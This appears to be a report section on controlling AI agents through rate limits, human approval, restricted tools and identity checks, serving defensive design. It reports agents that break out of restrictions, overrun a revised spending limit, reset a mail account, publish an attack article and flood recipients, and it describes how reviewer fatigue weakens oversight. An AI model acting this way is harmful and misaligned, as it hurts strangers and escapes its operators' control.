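Some operators will pay the fee, as the phisher would. A spy who wants one official's password can also afford a one-cent fee. A company with $10,000 could send a million unwanted advertisements at a cent each. The recipients would get nothing for the time they lost unless the fee went to them.

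## Limiting actions, accounts and permissions instead of money

A price restrains an agent only if its operator cannot or will not pay. Operators and online services can instead limit what an agent does, regardless of cost. The main argument for such limits is that a rule can target the harmful part of an action. The club secretary's agent annoyed people by writing again every morning to everyone who had not answered. A rule allowing two messages per person would have stopped this after the second morning and still let the agent invite everybody. A budget could not have distinguished repeated reminders from first invitations, because they cost the same to send.

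A rule that limits something other than money can cap how often an agent acts, require a person's approval, or restrict its tools. The service or person the agent deals with can also check who runs it and how it has behaved before.

### Counting actions

The software that carries out an agent's requests can apply a rate limit by recording the time of each message it sends. Before sending another, it counts the messages from the past 24 hours and blocks the new one if the agent has reached its limit. Google counts this way for its business email accounts. If the count restarted at midnight instead, an agent with a limit of 50 a day could send 50 messages just before midnight and 50 more just after.

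The effect of a limit depends on what it counts. Google lets each paid account send 2,000 messages a day, to no more than 2,000 different people outside the organisation. Five messages to one address count as one recipient, so the cap on recipients does not stop an agent from writing to the same person repeatedly. Preventing this requires a separate limit on messages to each recipient.

Those who receive an agent's work can also set limits. In June, GitHub (2026) began letting projects cap how many pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) an outsider may have open at once. With a cap of three, an outsider cannot fill the queue with 50 requests, however fast an agent writes them. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, requests opened by an agent count towards its user's limit, and a project can exempt people it trusts. Developers merged about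 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month, while a person still takes about as long to review one.

GitHub acknowledges that the cap does not help when someone sends one pull request to each of several hundred projects. Since August, an organisation has been able to apply a cap to all its projects from one place, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026), but this does not cover projects in other organisations.

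### Asking a person first

Some actions do all their damage the first time, so any rate limit above zero is too high for them. The operator can instead require a person's approval. The software holds the agent's request, shows the person exactly what the agent is about to do, and carries it out only if the person agrees.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests sorting actions by risk. Automatic rules would handle minor, easily reversed actions, and a person would review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to affect outsiders. The bicycle shop's owner would then never have to approve fetching a web page, but would read the forum article before the agent posted it.

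The approval has to come just before the act. Reid and colleagues describe an agent allowed to spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware. During several days of negotiation, its employer cuts the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its permission only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. An approval could also become outdated if the agent rewrites a message after a person has approved it. If nobody is available to approve each act, a waiting period gives people some time to cancel it.

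Approval also moves part of the external cost back to the operator. If an operator's time is worth $20 an hour, spending 30 seconds reading each message before it goes out costs 16.7 cents per message. That equals the fee that would have covered the recipient's lost time, but it requires no payment system.

### Taking tools away

An agent can act only through its tools, so an operator can prevent some acts by withholding a tool or limiting what it can do. The bicycle shop could give its agent a mail tool that sends only to existing customers and people who have written to the shop. Ordinary code would check each address against a list of these people, so text planted in a web page could not make the tool send mail to anyone else. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar list for the online services an agent may connect to.

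They also advise organisations to consider what all their agents could do together. One agent may be able to read customer records but not post online, while another can post online but not read the records. If the first can ask the second to publish something, together they can leak a customer's address.

A badly chosen set of tools can lead an agent to do more harm. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent with no tool for deleting a single email reset its whole mail account. Capable agents may also break out of their restrictions, as OpenAI's did before they entered Hugging Face's systems. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that testers take the place of the model and try to get past the controls.

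Narrow tools also make an agent less useful. The shop may have wanted an agent to find new customers, but a mail tool that reaches only existing customers cannot do that.

### What email providers require

A recipient's mail provider can check where a message came from and how people responded to the sender's earlier mail, but it cannot see whether an agent had approval to send the message.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts all messages from the same main domain together, and a sender that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. Bulk senders must prove that their mail comes from their domain. They must also include a one-click way to unsubscribe in marketing messages and act on unsubscribe requests within 48 hours.

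Google also tells email senders to keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, that is five and 15 reports a day. Mail from senders who exceed these limits is less likely to reach an inbox. A sender above 0.3% also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until it stays below that level for seven days in a row. Since November 2025, Google has been rejecting more of the mail that breaks its requirements.

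Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* sets a similar threshold for large senders, at more than 5,000 emails a day to Outlook.com accounts. Since May 2025, mail from these senders that fails Microsoft's authentication checks has gone to the junk folder, and Microsoft may reject later messages.

Reputation also matters for smaller senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines* advises new senders to start with a few messages and increase the number slowly. When several senders share an internet address, one sender's bad behaviour can hurt delivery for all of them, so a platform that hosts many agents has a reason to restrain the worst ones.

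These rules leave large gaps. Google's requirements cover mail to personal Gmail accounts but not to the work accounts it hosts, where a journalist or professor may receive most unwanted pitches. The authentication checks identify a domain but not the person responsible for the mail, and a domain's owner can pass them and still send unwanted mail. An agent that sends 40 emails a day is also far below the bulk threshold.

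### A human who answers for the code

Several open-source projects require more from contributors than a valid account. One is LLVM, which maintains free software for turning source code into working programs. Its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* reports a rise in AI-assisted nuisance contributions during 2025. LLVM now requires contributors to read everything an AI tool has written for them before asking anyone else to review it. They must be able to answer questions about the work and are fully accountable for it. The policy also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval.

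LLVM's reason is similar to the argument about external costs. Its "golden rule" is that a submission should be worth more to the project than the time spent reviewing it. Maintainers can label a submission that fails this test as extractive, and moderators can lock the discussion if the contributor does not improve the submission.

Other projects have similar rules. SciPy's *AI Policy* and NumPy's *AI Policy*, which govern two widely used libraries for scientific computing, forbid agents to submit code on their own. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* allows only humans to add the line certifying a contributor's legal right to submit the code. It also forbids an assistant looking for bugs to send anything itself.

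A project cannot easily tell whether a contributor has read the code, but the rule still gives maintainers a simple reason to close a request without debating its quality. The rule applies only within the project, so Matplotlib's similar rule did not stop an agent from attacking Shambaugh on the agent's own website.

### What stopped Tenner

An email that Schneier published in September 2026 describes several of these restrictions from an agent's perspective. The sender, which signed itself Tenner, was the agent with $4.75 in its wallet and 24 hours to reach $10. It wrote that it was not allowed to use its operator's identity, forge documents or get around identity verification. It also had to admit to being an AI if anyone sincerely asked.

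According to the email, identity checks blocked the agent "zero times in twenty hours" because something else always stopped it first. CAPTCHAs kept it out of the newsletter service Substack and several social networks. GitHub refused it because of the reputation of its data-centre internet address. A forum deleted its post because the account was less than seven days old. Payment and freelance services such as Stripe and Upwork would have taken two days to release any earnings, but the agent had only one day.

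A lack of money once kept the agent from taking a job on a task market for AI agents. The market required no identification, but the only task that would have paid in time required a stake of $13.27, nearly three times what the agent had. Email was much less restricted, and mail servers accepted six of the agent's seven messages.

The deadline makes the delays look more effective than they usually are. A seven-day wait stops an agent that has only 24 hours, but an agent on iLands could wait a week. A person may also have been posing as an autonomous agent. When a reader suggested this, Schneier replied "Possibly" and added that both emails he had published read like AI writing. The email is therefore a useful list of obstacles that websites use, but weak evidence of how an unsupervised agent copes with them.

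Tenner also complained that it declared itself an AI in the first line of everything it posted, yet websites treated it like a scraper that hides what it is. If that is typical, an agent has more to gain from concealment. Websites cannot rely on such a declaration alone, because a badly behaved agent could make the same one. Reid and colleagues describe technical markers, such as the Web Bot Auth standard, that let an agent identify itself when it requests a page. A website could give agents that use such a marker a small allowance and withdraw it from any that misbehave. Agents would then have a reason to declare themselves, though only those whose operators adopt the marker would benefit.

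Some websites look for undeclared agents instead. The second email Schneier published came from a different agent, which had surveyed Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. The agent reported that eight of the 257 forums that require new users to apply had added an instruction meant only for AI models. One such instruction asks any bot to ignore the other questions and answer a sum. The agent acknowledged that this catches only naive models.

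### A hundred sales agents and one journalist

Suppose a company runs 100 sales agents, each with its own email account. Each agent may send 50 messages a day, at most 20 of them to people it has never contacted. If someone does not reply, the agent may follow up once, after at least a week. These limits are cautious for a single agent.

Now suppose all 100 agents decide that the same journalist would be a good customer. If there are k agents and each may send r messages to one person, that person can receive

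M = k × r

messages. On the first day, the journalist gets 100. At 30 seconds each, they take 50 minutes to read, which is worth $16.67 at the rate assumed earlier. A week later, another 100 arrive. On each of those days, every agent has used one of its 50 messages and spent about 0.7 cents, so neither its rate limit nor its compute budget registers a problem.

The company can prevent this by adding limits that all the agents share.

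| Limit | Each agent | All 100 agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per day | 50 | 2,000 |
| New recipients per day | 20 | 500 |
| Messages to someone who has not replied | 2, a week apart | 2, a week apart |
| Messages after a request to stop | 0 | 0 |

With the shared limits, the journalist receives two messages instead of 200. The limit on new recipients also reduces the number of strangers the company can reach in a day from 2,000 to 500, and their total reading time from 16.7 hours to 4.2 hours. The agents can still send at least 1,500 messages a day to people who already deal with the company.

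To limit how often they contact the same person, agents need a shared record of recipients. Before an agent writes to someone, the software must check the record and reserve that person in a single step. Otherwise two agents could check at the same moment, find no earlier message and both write. iLands was considering this kind of control after its agents flooded some recipients with messages.

Google's rules would give the company another reason for restraint. Without the shared limits, its agents could send 5,000 messages a day. If all of these went from one domain to personal Gmail accounts, Google would permanently classify the company as a bulk sender. A single journalist could then raise the company's spam rate to 0.3% by reporting 15 of the 100 messages as spam, but only after receiving them.

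A company's record does not show what other companies send. If 100 companies each ran one sales agent, the journalist could get 100 messages even if every agent stayed within its own limits. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails when agents compete for a shared resource, because agents that hold back lose out to those that do not. They had computing credits and water in mind, but agents could also compete this way for a reader's attention. Only the journalist's mail provider sees all the messages, so it would have to set the limit, perhaps by holding back any first messages from strangers beyond ten a day.

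### Who can apply each brake

Reid and colleagues assign controls according to who governs the agents. An organisation that runs all the agents in a system can by itself restrict their tools, limit their actions and appoint reviewers. Where several organisations share one platform, the platform should enforce quotas and be able to slow or pause all participants. On the open internet, an organisation can still control its own agents, but no central authority can issue identities or keep a record of conduct that everyone trusts. Standards bodies and governments would have to help build systems for both.

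Their report concentrates on agents that deal with other agents, and it lists possible controls without testing them. But the division of responsibility also fits most of the activities covered here. Approval requirements and tool restrictions depend on the operator being willing to use them, while a service can impose rate limits and identity checks on operators who don't want them. The ratings below are judgements based on the cases in earlier sections.

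| Activity | Rate limits | Approval | Restricted tools | Identity or reputation checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited email | Strong if agents share a limit per recipient | Good for first contacts | Strong if the agent can write only to known contacts | Good against new or widely reported senders |
| Phishing | Reduce the number of victims | Good if the operator is honest | Good if the operator is honest | Weak if the sender uses a hijacked account |
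| Computer intrusion | Weak, since a few actions may be enough | Good only if reviewers understand each step | Strong unless the agent breaks out | Weak against stolen passwords |
| Attack article | None, since one is enough | Strong if the operator is honest | Strong if the agent cannot publish | Help to trace the operator afterwards |
| Cancelling a stranger's booking | None, since one is enough | Strong if the operator is honest | Strong if the agent can change only its user's bookings | Strong if the service checks whose booking it is |
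| Scraping | Strong unless the scraper uses many addresses | Impractical for each page | Good if the operator lists permitted sites | Good against crawlers that identify themselves |
| Opening free accounts in bulk | Weak unless the provider counts per person | Strong if the operator is honest | Strong if the agent cannot register accounts | Strong, but costly in privacy |

In the gym booking case, the best remedy would have been a booking system that prevented one customer from cancelling another's place, rather than a limit on the agent or a check on its operator's character.

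### Many accounts

A limit of 50 messages per account lets someone with 100 accounts send 5,000. Security experts call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but that security researchers could find only around 17,000 people behind them, or about 88 agents per person. If each agent were limited to 50 messages a day, the average person's agents could still send 4,400 a day.

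A service can make extra accounts less useful by raising the limits on new accounts slowly. Google limits trial accounts for its business email to 500 messages a day. It raises the limit for a paying customer only after the customer's domain has paid at least $100 in total, and the increase can take another 75 days. A payment cap helps here because the bicycle shop's $50 would not be enough to raise the limit for even one new domain. Services can also look for groups of accounts that behave alike, as online marketplaces do to find fake reviews.

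None of this stops an attacker who takes over established accounts, because each one has a real owner and a good record. A per-account limit still restricts how much the attacker can send from each account before its owner notices.

### Tired reviewers

Reading all 5,000 messages that the sales agents could send in a day would take almost 42 hours, or more than five people working full time. Under that pressure, reviewers tend to approve requests by reflex or assume that the software is right. Reid and colleagues warn that scrutiny can weaken this way long before any visible failure. Reviewers may eventually lose the skill to judge the work.

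It is more practical to require approval for fewer actions. Reviewing only the 500 first contacts would take about four hours. Reviewing only public posts and deletions would take ten minutes if there were 20 a day. Reid and colleagues also suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when requests exceed it. To check whether reviewers are paying attention, an organisation can slip in requests it knows are bad. If a reviewer stops only 12 out of 20, the organisation should not rely on approval to catch an unprovoked attack on a stranger.

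Some operators will not want to review anything their agents do. The person behind the agent that attacked Shambaugh usually told it to respond to comments without asking first. Projects such as LLVM can ban unreviewed contributions from their own spaces, but nobody can make such an operator read an article before the agent posts it elsewhere.

### The cost in privacy

To count people rather than accounts, a service has to know which accounts belong to the same person. Reid and colleagues note that existing methods often rely on government documents, phone numbers or payment cards. An employee who wants to post anonymously about unsafe working conditions would have to trust the website with a passport scan, which hackers might steal or a court might demand. People without a passport, phone or card could lose access.

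Cryptography could reduce how much people have to reveal. A trusted body would check a person's documents once and issue a digital credential. A website could then confirm that the visitor is a real person who has no other account there, without learning the visitor's name. Technical standards for such credentials exist, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted body that issues them for agents. Credentials are also hard to cancel once issued, because nobody tracks everyone who might rely on them. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem but do not suit agents that run for months.

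A service can also require identity checks only for large-scale activity. A website could let anyone read and post a few comments anonymously, but ask for identification from someone who wants to post hundreds of times a day. For many purposes, a record of good conduct is enough without identification. GitHub plans to let contributors exceed a project's cap automatically if the project has accepted their work before, their account is old enough or they belong to a known organisation. The first two conditions don't require a legal name, though an honest newcomer starts with the same small allowance as everyone else.
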